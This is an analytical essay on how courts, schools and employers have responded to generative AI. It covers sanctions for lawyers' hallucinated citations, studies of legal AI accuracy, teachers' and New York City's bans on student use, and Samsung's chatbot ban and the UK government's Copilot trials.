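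The English High Court also relied on existing duties, but threatened more serious consequences. In *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), two judges dealt together with a barrister who had cited five nonexistent cases on behalf of a homeless man and a solicitor whose filings cited 18. The solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that submitting false material could amount to contempt of court or, at worst, a serious crime. They thought published guidance had not been enough, so they told the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make lawyers follow it.

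In 2023, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring anyone filing a document to certify that no generative AI had helped to draft it, or that a human had checked all the generated text for accuracy (quoted in King & Spalding, 2024). An article in the Texas Lawbook objected that the rule largely repeated existing ones and might lead to "satellite litigation", in which the parties argue about how a brief was written rather than the case itself.

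In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit's judges dropped the proposal. In *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, they reminded lawyers of their existing duty to check filings and said that "I used AI" would not excuse a failure to do so. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, called this a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*. In February 2026 the same court, without a special rule, fined a lawyer $2,500 over false citations.

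### Judges who forbid AI or require certificates

Federal judges can set rules for their own courtrooms, and some decided that existing duties were not enough. Weeks before Castel's order, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a human had checked the generated language against printed law reports or a traditional database. His reasons were that AI tools make things up and that they may be biased in ways a court should not accept, since they are not bound by the oath lawyers take to set aside their prejudices.

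Two federal judges in Ohio, Michael Newman and Christopher Boyko, went further and banned using AI to prepare any filing. Newman exempted ordinary search engines and legal databases such as Westlaw and Lexis. That exemption made more sense when those services only retrieved documents, but they now include generative AI, and lawyers have filed false citations from them. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies. Vaquill found that only 117 of the American entries involving lawyers identified a tool. Roughly 30 to 40 of those involved products sold to lawyers, which a ban on chatbots alone would not have covered.

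Courts have recently preferred rules that require filers to check their citations. Under a May 2026 rule change by Florida's Supreme Court, filers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. *Commit or Abstain* (2026) describes similar proposals in California and Texas. These rules are easier to apply than a ban on AI, because a judge can look up a case but usually cannot tell whether someone used AI to write a paragraph. They also cover a lawyer who copies a false citation from an opponent's brief or a blog.

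A ban is easier to defend for witness statements, because their value lies in being the witness's own account, and checking the facts in an AI-written statement doesn't make it one. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a crime victim's mother and asked for a victim statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The appeal judges said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. In October 2026, according to the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, the Civil Justice Council recommended that factual witnesses in English civil cases declare that AI had not generated or influenced the content of their statements.

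### How often legal AI tools are wrong

Early tests of AI on legal questions are now out of date. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which general chatbots gave false answers to between 58% and 88% of questions about federal court cases, with GPT-4 the best and Llama 2 the worst. Companies that sell legal research tools claimed to have solved the problem with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database of real documents and the model answers from what it finds. In *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put about 200 questions to such tools in 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, although one company had promised "hallucination-free" citations. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis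 AI* (2026) cautions that the companies have since replaced those versions.

More recent tests mostly count false citations, so their lower figures are not directly comparable. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, Princeton) tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The models improved greatly between GPT-3.5 and the early versions of GPT-4o, but GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, got 6.57% of its citations wrong, worse than the best earlier model. Newer models also cited more cases, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

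The best models of late 2026 do much better. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and checked every statute section they cited from memory. The strongest almost never invented one. GLM 5.3 Flash, a smaller Chinese model, invented 14.9% of the sections it cited, and a version of it with extra legal training invented 11.1%. The danger therefore depends heavily on the model, and people without a lawyer are more likely to use a free one.

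As on Wikipedia, invented sources are the easiest errors to find. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) points to a free lookup service that shows whether a case exists. A lawyer still has to read the case, and she normally needs a paid service to find out whether a later court has overturned it. Hicks also cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes made unnecessary concessions or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. These errors involve no false citations, so only a lawyer who knows the case would notice them.

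AI can do part of the checking. *Who Checks the Citations* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested a GPT-5 agent with access to legal databases on excerpts from old appeal briefs with inserted errors. The agent caught every nonexistent case and 84% of the real cases cited for points they did not support, but only 18% of wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Its overall recall (the share of errors found) was 84.4%, and its F1 score, which combines recall with the accuracy of the warnings, was 55%. These figures imply that about three in five of its warnings were false alarms. The tool could help a lawyer decide what to read but could not yet replace that reading.

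### Trials of people doing legal work with AI

Researchers have run several randomised trials of AI in legal work, mostly with law students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave about 60 students four drafting tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. GPT-4 cut the time by 12% to 32%, depending on the task, and made little difference to the quality of most of the work.

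In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 127 students, six tasks and two newer tools. Work quality per minute rose 34% to 140% on most tasks. Students using o1-preview, a general OpenAI model, produced more invented material than students working without AI, while those using Vincent, a legal tool that searches a database, produced about the same amount.

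*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a trial of a custom tool for reviewing default judgments, which courts grant to creditors when debtors never reply. Reviewers with the tool were significantly faster and significantly more accurate. The task is narrow, the reviewer has the documents at hand, and the tool highlights and cites the passages it relies on, so each suggestion is quick to confirm. The paper also describes an earlier trial with 206 law students, in which highlighted passages cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

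These trials measure supervised drafting and reviewing, but not the harm done when an invented case reaches a judge, the harm that matters most for a filed brief.

### When checking pays

A lawyer gains from using AI on a task when

time saved > time spent checking + (chance of a missed error × cost of that error).

Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and an AI tool saves her four hours, or $1,200, on a brief with 20 citations. Suppose also that the tool gets one citation in 100 wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 is wrong is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Skimming the draft takes her half an hour, or $150, and we can assume it catches no false citations. If she also opens every cited case, at six minutes each, the checking costs $750 in total and the chance of a missed error falls to 1%.

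A false citation in a first draft that only a colleague will see might take half an hour to fix, at a cost of $150. In a filed brief, it might cost $10,000 in penalties, the other side's fees and lost business. These figures are illustrative.

| Use | Time saved | Checking | Chance × cost of a missed error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, skimmed | $1,200 | $150 | 18% × $150 = $27 | gain of $1,023 |
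| Filed brief, skimmed | $1,200 | $150 | 18% × $10,000 = $1,800 | loss of $750 |
| Filed brief, every case opened | $1,200 | $750 | 1% × $10,000 = $100 | gain of $350 |

The tool and its error rate are the same in every row. Skimming the output is sensible for the draft but reckless for the brief, where full checking makes the tool worth using. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, the chance of at least one false citation among 20 would be about 74%, and skimming a filed brief would be far worse. If a mistake could make a client lose her home, even a 1% risk after full checking might be too high, in which case the lawyer should do the research herself.

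The calculation also shows why fines may not be enough. On these numbers, opening every case is worth the extra $600 only if a missed error would cost the lawyer more than about $3,500. The median penalty in Vaquill's count was $3,000. If a fine of that size were her only concern, she would be slightly better off skimming, and much better off if judges and opponents overlooked half of all false citations. Most lawyers have more to lose than the fine, including their clients and reputation. But the lawyer's calculation leaves out the hours that her opponents and the judge spend looking for cases that do not exist, and the median penalty is probably too low to make her take those hours into account.

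### Whether personal responsibility has worked

After *Mata*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) hoped the publicity would keep many lawyers from making the same mistake. He later called this naive. The English warning of June 2025 did not end the problem either. Bot Mutiny reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, including a $21 million dispute in which a barrister relied on an invented ruling.

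Training and policies do not reliably stop lawyers from filing invented material. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not exist, although the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned of the error, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalize the firm. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had repeatedly encountered invented citations reported checking more (4.2 out of 5) than those who had encountered none (2.8). The survey cannot show whether encountering fakes led students to check more, since people who check more will also find more fakes.

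Robert reports that the number of cases Charlotin recorded fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fall may shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions. His total grew by about 1,620 between late December 2025 and late November 2026, but only 1,390 of the cases date from 2026, so he must have added more than 200 from earlier years. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI tools. If he is right, the fall is weak evidence that lawyers have become more careful.

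Charlotin does not consider the problem a major one. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, estimates how common it is by comparing about 955 known American cases involving AI hallucinations with the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, which gives one in about 41,000. Neither number is suitable for judging the risk of using AI, because the 955 leaves out every false citation that nobody noticed or that a judge let pass without comment, and the 40 million includes a great many cases in which nobody used AI.

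Clio also estimates that those cases contain about 200 million filings. Suppose AI helped to write 5% of them, or 10 million. If courts reported every filing with an invented citation, about 0.01% of the AI-assisted filings had one. If courts reported only one in 100 such filings, the rate was close to 1%. The number of reported cases is consistent with either rate, and it can't show whether lawyers are becoming more careless. Reported cases involving lawyers could multiply because more lawyers use AI, because judges have started to look for invented citations, or because Charlotin has become better at finding decisions.

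Scientists have a better measure of invented citations. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and conservatively estimated that authors published 146,932 invented references in 2025. Courts could do the same with a random sample of filings. A ban on AI may work no better than the existing duties, because lawyers who don't open the cases they cite may ignore it too. Courts could test this by comparing judges who ban AI with colleagues in the same district who do not.

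The stronger criticism of relying on personal responsibility is that most people who file invented citations are not lawyers. They have no licence to lose, may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and often cannot afford the databases they would need to check one. Wikipedia's argument from scale applies better to them than to lawyers, because they can produce long filings in minutes that a judge's staff must then check. But a ban would take away the only legal help some of them have. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts instead explain the risk in their guidance for people without lawyers, give them free access to published opinions, and automatically screen the citations in each new filing. Software can already find citations to nonexistent cases almost perfectly, though this is the simplest part of the screening.

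## Teachers who refuse, and the case for allowing student use

Schools and universities assign written work mostly so that students learn by doing it, whereas a court needs an accurate brief, whatever the lawyer learned from writing it. A philosophy teacher sets a 1,500-word essay on whether doctors may help patients die because students learn to reason by writing it. Careful checking protects lawyers and their clients from AI errors, but it does much less for students, who may learn nothing from submitting an AI-written essay even if it is flawless.

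### The educators' open letter

In July 2025, Australian and American academics started *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025). By November 2026 it had 1,467 signatures, many of them from university lecturers. The signatories believe that education should teach people to act for themselves, and that current generative AI weakens that ability.

Some of their reasons concern how companies made the tools, including exploited labour, pirated creative work and rising emissions. Others concern the output, which they call biased and full of misinformation. They also see too little evidence that AI helps students learn, and they fear that young people will become emotionally dependent on chatbots, which they link to mental health crises and suicides. The signatories pledge not to:

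- use generative AI to mark or comment on student work, or to design any part of a course
- promote products built on models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or let deals with companies compromise academic freedom
- accept sales claims without evidence, or spread hype
- train students to use AI in place of their own intellectual effort
- undermine academic integrity by promoting unethical products to students or staff
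- rewrite the curriculum to add "AI literacy"
- help force colleagues to use technology that those colleagues find unethical.

In the remaining pledge, they promise to respect students who refuse AI too. They ask institutions and policymakers to honour their right to keep all these commitments.

Furze, in *The Right to Resist*, defends the signatories although he uses AI himself and teaches others to use it. He argues that critics who call the letter an attempt to ban AI have misread it, because the pledges bind only the people who make them. That is true of most of the pledges, since a lecturer who marks essays without AI imposes nothing on her colleagues. But the signatories also write that they "do not support the use of GenAI in education", which goes further than abstaining themselves, and they promise nothing to students who want to use the tools.

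The right to refuse is easiest to grant when a course has nothing to do with AI, and Furze observes that very few courses outside computer science require teachers to cover it. But if a vocational course promises to train students on particular AI tools and its teacher refuses, the college has to find somebody else to teach that part, or the students miss training they enrolled for.

### Two philosophers who ban AI from their classes

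Daniel Burkett, who teaches philosophy at Binghamton University in New York State, goes further than the letter and forbids students to use generative AI in class work. Burkett (2025), in *Why My Students Shouldn’t Use AI*, gives three moral arguments. The one about harm to creators runs as follows:

1. Developers train chatbots on other people's work, and chatbots do not credit it.
2. A student who uses a chatbot's text therefore cannot credit the people whose ideas shaped it.
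3. If she submits the text, she passes off their ideas as her own, which is plagiarism.

Burkett considers the objection that human minds also absorb and recombine other people's work. Burkett answers that a writer who unknowingly echoes a forgotten book does not mean to claim someone else's idea, whereas people who use ChatGPT know that its text depends on uncredited work.

This complaint differs from the charge that training is theft, because it would apply even if developers had paid every author. It is also weaker. Most of what students believe came from teachers, friends and books they can no longer name, and nobody calls that plagiarism. A student who states which paragraphs ChatGPT wrote is not claiming them as her own. The argument also does not apply to a student who asks a chatbot to explain a passage of Kant, rereads the passage, and cites Kant. At most, it supports a rule on AI-generated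 text in submitted work.

In making an environmental argument, Burkett cites one estimate that ChatGPT uses as much power as 33,000 homes, and another that an AI answer can cause almost fifty times the emissions of a web search. Burkett grants that some harmful practices are worth continuing, but doesn't count planning holidays or drafting social media posts among them. However, ordinary text questions use so little electricity that the argument is only a weak reason to forbid them.

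The remaining argument is that AI harms the user. Burkett's students have to consider whether the climate crisis is a reason to have fewer children, or whether doctors should help patients die. Burkett argues that students who get their answers from an algorithm miss the point of the course because they never form a judgement of their own.

Two weeks later, a colleague at Michigan State University gave further reasons in *Why My Students Shouldn't Use AI Either* (Schultz, 2025). Schultz worries that AI weakens accountability. When Schultz's car insurance rose by $23 after an accident, nobody at the company could explain the figure, because the system had produced it. Schultz wants students to be able to answer for their ideas. Schultz also argues that chatbots sound neutral on political questions when they cannot be, and wants to offer students a refuge from a technology that employers will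 probably make them use later.

Schultz's most useful point is that editing is part of the exercise. Students typically report that they write a draft themselves and ask AI to make it more professional, but Schultz considers choosing words carefully and repairing the logic of a paragraph to be among the skills a philosophy essay is supposed to develop. A rule that lets students use AI once they have written a draft would therefore let them skip some of that practice.

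### Which arguments survive de Fine Licht's critique

Karl de Fine Licht's June 2025 paper on university policy predates both columns but examines several of the same arguments. De Fine Licht considers whether a single university has a strong moral reason to ban or heavily restrict student use. This framing favours permission, because it is much easier to show that one university makes no difference than that all universities together make none.

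De Fine Licht makes other environmental arguments besides the point that companies train models for the whole market. Newer models need less energy, and universities could pay to offset emissions or choose suppliers in countries with clean power. Water is a possible exception, because students' AI use might make a difference where water is scarce, but a ban would help only if students obeyed it. De Fine Licht also cites an estimate that AI can produce text or images with 130 to 2,900 times less carbon than a person doing equivalent work. That comparison does not suit education, because a student's emissions from food and heating continue whether or not a chatbot writes her essay.

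A critic might reply that a university that allows students to use AI encourages others to do the same, and that its graduates will take an uncritical attitude to AI into their jobs. De Fine Licht answers that few universities are prestigious enough to have such influence, and that a university can teach its students to be critical. By this reasoning, Harvard and MIT may have stricter duties than most universities.

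The argument about underpaid workers is a better reason to press AI companies for change than to ban their tools. De Fine Licht believes universities could do this together, since the companies recruit their graduates and want them as customers. But he admits that many universities would probably fall short. A university that cites this alternative but does not pursue it has not answered the people who wanted a ban.

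A ban might worsen students' privacy by sending them to free tools that protect their data less. De Fine Licht does not examine copying separately but thinks similar reasoning would apply to it. One university's refusal would not prevent any copying, but that does not settle whether the university should profit from it.

The paper is least convincing on learning. De Fine Licht relies on workplace evidence that bans lead to secret use, and adds that teachers who want students to have a skill such as writing should test it under supervision. But AI use may stop students from learning even if they hide it. The learning argument holds up better than the other arguments for a ban because it does not depend on complicity in anyone else's wrong. A teacher has a duty to her own students, and her rules can affect what they learn. The argument's strength depends on whether AI prevents learning.

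### Tools that give answers and tools that tutor

The best-known trial supports the teachers' worry. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. According to Tech & Learning, the students were in grades 9 to 11 and the trial took place in the 2023–24 school year. After a maths lesson from their teacher, students practised with no AI, with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or with GPT Tutor, which gave hints designed by teachers and had instructions not to reveal the answer. Students were assigned to these groups at random.

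During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam taken without AI, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this loss, but its users did only about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI. Good work with an AI tool is therefore poor evidence of learning.

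Later trials are more favourable. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, pooled 14 trials that gave learners AI and then tested them without it. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations (SD), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of her class to about the 58th percentile. For comparison, they cite a median gain of 0.10 SD across 747 trials of educational programmes of all kinds. The letter's claim that there is too little evidence of learning gains was reasonable in July 2025 but is now out of date.

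Many of those trials used specially designed tools, so Contractor and Reyes also ran one with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use ChatGPT, and about 70% of those did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD), though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. No students broke the rules on the later test, but those with access did so more often on the first, which may explain about a fifth of their initial gain.

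The results depended on how students used the tool. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that 61% of the users worked with ChatGPT, mostly asking it to explain things, while 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. Students who had it do the work submitted essays 1.5 SD better than those of students without AI, but a week later, writing unaided, they had lost the whole advantage. This comparison is weak on its own because there were only about six such students, and they chose how to use the tool themselves.

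Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign some learners to a more demanding way of using the same tool, such as getting only hints or having to take notes. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. The demanding version raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD in four of them and made no clear difference in the other two. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review by a company that sells AI to schools, also cites studies in which general chatbots without such safeguards weakened critical thinking.

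AI tools built for tutoring can compete with human teaching. KQED reports on a study of fewer than 200 Harvard students in an introductory physics course, who learned more than twice as much, in less time, with a purpose-built AI tutor as in their usual class. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial of an AI maths tutor with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils did at least as well with it as with human tutors. But a human tutor checked each of the AI's messages before sending it, and had to edit almost a quarter of them by more than a character or two.

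In the summer of 2026, *StudentBench* (2026) removed that supervision. It compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test, and found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, meaning within 0.25 SD of each other. That margin is larger than the average effect in the 14 trials, so the gains could still differ by an amount that matters to students.

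### Why a student would let AI write the essay

Contractor and Reyes use a simple model to explain why the same tool can help one student and harm another. A student puts effort into research and into writing, both of which teach her something, and her essay is better if she knows more. Without AI, the knowledge she ends up with is

K = μω(R² + W²) + μq[W + φ(R² + W²)],

where R and W are how much she learns from each unit of effort on research and on writing, ω is how much she values knowledge, q is how much she values a good essay, φ is how far her knowledge improves the essay, and μ is higher when she finds effort easier. Everything before the second μ is what she learns because she wants to know. The rest is what she learns because she wants a good essay.

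If AI writes the essay, she no longer needs to work to produce a good one, and everything after the plus sign disappears. If AI acts as a tutor, it raises R. If φ is 0.5 and all the other values are 1, she ends up with 4 units of knowledge without AI and 2 if AI writes her essay. A tutor that raises R to 1.5 brings her to about 5.9, but only to 3.25 if it also writes the essay. A student who cares only about her grade, so that ω is 0, learns nothing once AI writes for her.

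In this model, a student hands over the essay when the AI's version is good enough compared with her own. Better AI therefore makes delegating more tempting, even as it becomes a better tutor. The Middlebury students had good reasons to learn, because they knew a test was coming and correct answers earned them lottery tickets. They also had the same amount of time with or without AI, whereas many students in ordinary courses use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who spent as long on it as other students scored the same as them.

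The evidence therefore supports Burkett's ban on AI-written essays much more strongly than it supports a ban on asking AI for explanations. It also supports supervised exams, because they give students a reason to learn even if they care only about grades. But the trials mostly measured learning in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. They did not test whether students who discuss assisted dying with a chatbot learn to form their own view of it, which is Burkett's main concern.

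Teachers also cannot leave the choice to students on the assumption that students know what is good for them. At Middlebury, students who had no access to AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points, more than six times its actual effect. Those who had been free to use it guessed 3 points, which was close. Letting students try AI under supervision may teach them more about its limits than a warning does.

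### New York City's ban, reversal and second ban

New York City's school system, the largest in the United States, has changed its position on AI twice. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, the city's education department blocked the chatbot on school devices and networks. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reported that the department feared harm to learning and doubted that the content was safe and accurate. Students could still use ChatGPT on their own devices, so the block most affected those who relied on the school's.

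In May, the schools chancellor, David Banks, withdrew the ban and promised in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* (Banks, 2023) to embrace the technology's potential. Education Week (2023) quotes him as saying that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what AI could do for students and teachers, who would need to understand it in their lives and work. He had no trial results to rely on, because Bastani and colleagues had not yet run their trial.

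In March 2026 the department proposed a traffic-light system that sorted AI uses into permitted, doubtful and forbidden. Taitt, in *No AI until high school*, reports that parents' groups campaigned for a moratorium and that more than half of the City Council asked the city to halt the expansion of AI in classrooms. On 2 September, the city announced a one-year moratorium on AI use by students below high school, who number nearly 600,000, or two-thirds of its students. Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, reports that Los Angeles also restricted student use.

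New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* gives the rules for 2026–27:

| Who | What the city allows |
|---|---|
| Children from age two to eighth grade | No software in which students use generative AI |
| High-school students | Two 45-minute lessons about AI. Supervised use only in career courses and five approved pilots |
| Students with disabilities and those learning English | Assistive technology and other necessary tools, in every grade |
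| Teachers | Approved AI for planning and routine tasks, but not for grading, monitoring behaviour or decisions about students |

The pilots can include at most 50,000 students. One tool helps students find evidence in texts for 15 minutes a week, and another coaches them in maths for 20 minutes, in class and not for homework. The city chose these tools partly because students do their own thinking when they use them. The experiments support distinguishing such tools from those that do the thinking for students, which the 2023 block did not do. But the moratorium also bars younger children from using tutoring tools, which some trials suggest can help. Contractor and Reyes summarise a trial in Sierra Leone in which 48 classes of seventh- and eighth-graders had lessons with or without a guided version of Google's Gemini for eight weeks. Classes with the tool gained 0.26 SD.

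One trial in Sierra Leone does not show that AI tutors would help in Brooklyn, and there is much less evidence about small children than about teenagers. A one-year pause is a reasonable response to that uncertainty if the city uses it to learn something. A coalition of parents, teachers, students and experts is due to report in April 2027. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) notes that officials have little hard data on how much AI schools were already using, and that they are disabling AI features in 38 programs they have not named. Without a record of earlier use or a group of younger pupils who keep the tools, the coalition will struggle to tell what the moratorium changed. The city could learn more from the high-school pilots if it picked classes by lottery and compared them with the rest.

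### Disability and language

Any ban burdens some students more than others. A dyslexic student may want a chatbot to put a dense article into plainer words, and a student writing in her third language may want it to correct her grammar. Schultz asks students not to use AI "for any reason", and neither Schultz nor Burkett discusses disability. American universities have a legal duty to make reasonable accommodations, so a disabled student could probably get an exemption. But she would have to ask for it, and if she were the only one allowed to use AI, her classmates might guess that she has a disability.

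New York's policy shows that a ban can include exemptions from the start. Schools must provide any technology named in a disabled student's official support plan, whatever the city decides about AI. The city also lets schools give disabled students and English learners other tools they need to follow lessons. But a child with undiagnosed difficulties has no plan and may depend on a teacher noticing them.

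Whether students should be allowed to use AI to correct their language depends on what the assignment is meant to teach. A student who uses it to correct verb endings in a philosophy essay still practices reasoning, though she may not if it rewrites her sentences. In an English class for newcomers, verb endings are what students are there to learn. A teacher who sets rules for each assignment can allow the correction in the philosophy class and forbid it in the English class, while a university-wide ban forbids it in both.

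De Fine Licht argues that bans also hurt students with little money, little time or weak schooling, who are more likely to use AI secretly and less likely to be able to afford tools that protect their data. Teachers who use detection software will sometimes accuse honest students, as Wikipedia's editors have accused honest contributors. Supervised writing avoids that problem, but it gives students less practice in writing long essays and may be harder for those who need extra time.

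### "AI is here to stay"

People who want schools to adopt AI often argue that schools have no real choice. Writing Commons' *Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution* points to near-universal use among students and office workers and to the trillions of dollars going into data centres, and concludes that resistance is "neither realistic nor sustainable".

Mitchell-Yellin compares using AI to eating meat and argues that widespread use does not show that something is right. Mitchell-Yellin also says that universities give staff plenty of guidance on how to use AI but almost none on whether to use it, and notes that the universities of Michigan and Texas both call climate change one of humanity's greatest challenges, yet their web pages on generative AI did not mention its environmental impact. Furze adds that a technology can be everywhere without being inevitable, and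 that talk of inevitability mainly benefits the companies that sell it.

A better version of the argument is that students will need to understand AI at work, so schools should prepare them. People can weigh this claimed benefit against the harms. Furze replies that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg had no AI lessons at school and have done well out of AI. The comparison is poor because nobody else their age had such lessons either.

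But the need for preparation does not mean that students should use AI in every subject or at every age. They can learn how a chatbot works and where it goes wrong in a few lessons, and instructions for using today's tools will soon be out of date. Learning to judge a chatbot's argument about assisted dying takes much longer, and students do it partly by writing such arguments themselves.

New York's policy shows that the spread of AI doesn't settle whether students should use it at school. In March 2026 the city's chancellor, Kamar Samuels, wrote to parents that "AI is here", according to the Brooklyn Eagle, and proposed rules for using it. Six months later, Samuels and the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, stopped two-thirds of the city's students from using it at school. In *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026), Mamdani rejected the technology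 industry's view that AI-powered early education is inevitable and necessary. High-school students will still get two lessons on how AI works.

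## Samsung's ban and the British government's Copilot trials

An employer usually cares more about the finished work than about what a worker learns by doing it, so it has less reason than a school to object to a first draft written by AI. Samsung Electronics banned chatbots in 2023 to protect its secrets and began to allow them again three years later. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 officials Copilot, an AI assistant, and asked them how much time it saved.

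### What Samsung banned

In early April 2023, Korean media reported that Samsung employees had pasted confidential material into ChatGPT. One had uploaded source code while asking for help with a faulty database, and another had shared an entire meeting to get minutes quickly (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*). OpenAI could use what people typed into ChatGPT to train its models.

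About a month later, Samsung banned generative AI on company-owned computers, tablets and phones, and on its internal networks. According to The Star's *Samsung bans staff’s AI use after spotting ChatGPT data leak* (2023), Samsung explained in a memo that chatbot companies store data on their own servers, where Samsung could not easily retrieve or delete it, and that other users might see it. Employees could still use chatbots on their own devices, but Samsung asked them not to enter company information and warned that they could lose their jobs for breaking the rules. *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023) reports that the ban applied to the Device eXperience division, which makes phones and home appliances.

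Samsung objected to what employees put into the chatbot, including source code. The objection would apply even if the chatbot never made a mistake and its developer had paid every author whose work was used to train it.

Samsung's ban also covered harmless uses, such as asking a chatbot to explain a public technical standard. The company could have forbidden employees only from entering confidential material, as it did on personal devices. But a company cannot easily read every question before an employee sends it, and it cannot get a secret back, whereas a Wikipedia editor can delete a bad paragraph. That is a good reason to stop all use for a while. Samsung told staff it was "temporarily restricting" the tools until it had a secure way to use them. Meanwhile, it was building its own AI for translation, summaries and programming, and working on ways to block uploads of sensitive information.

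### What Samsung allows now

The restriction lasted about three years, during which Samsung encouraged staff to use its in-house AI, Gauss. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026) reports that the Device eXperience division officially allowed the three outside services alongside Gauss from 12 June 2026. According to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*, Samsung chose them after a pilot with about 2,500 employees and plans detailed rules for different kinds of job.

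The chip-making division had no date for allowing outside AI at that point. Ten days later, OpenAI announced in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) that all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea, and Device eXperience staff worldwide, would get a business version of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, with data protection and controls on who can see what. 서 (2026) reported in *AI에게 일 맡기는 삼성…15개 계열사 보안 인력 확보전* that fifteen Samsung affiliates have also been recruiting security and governance staff, because AI that carries out work on its own creates new risks of leaks and misused permissions.

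Samsung still has to trust an outside company with its information, so it now relies on contracts and access controls to manage a risk it refused to take in 2023. Part of the solution was available early, since Gordon reported in the week of the ban that OpenAI would stop training on business subscribers' conversations by default. A review every six months might have shown Samsung sooner which of its reasons for the ban still held. Samsung also had a commercial interest in changing its policy, because it is working with OpenAI to supply memory chips for data centres.

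### Two British evaluations of Copilot

Herald Business reports no results from Samsung's pilot, but British government departments have published theirs. They tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts an LLM into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs and can search the files the user has permission to open.

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 20,000 staff in twelve organisations, who had the tool for the last three months of 2024. In a survey near the end, staff estimated how much time they saved each day by choosing a range, from under five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts took the middle of each range, counted the highest as 60 minutes, and averaged the 7,115 responses to get 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

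This figure probably overstates the average saving across all licence holders. Only 2% of the people who answered had never used Copilot, but about 20% of licence holders were inactive in any 30-day period once the trial was under way. If the inactive people saved nothing, the average falls to about 21 minutes.

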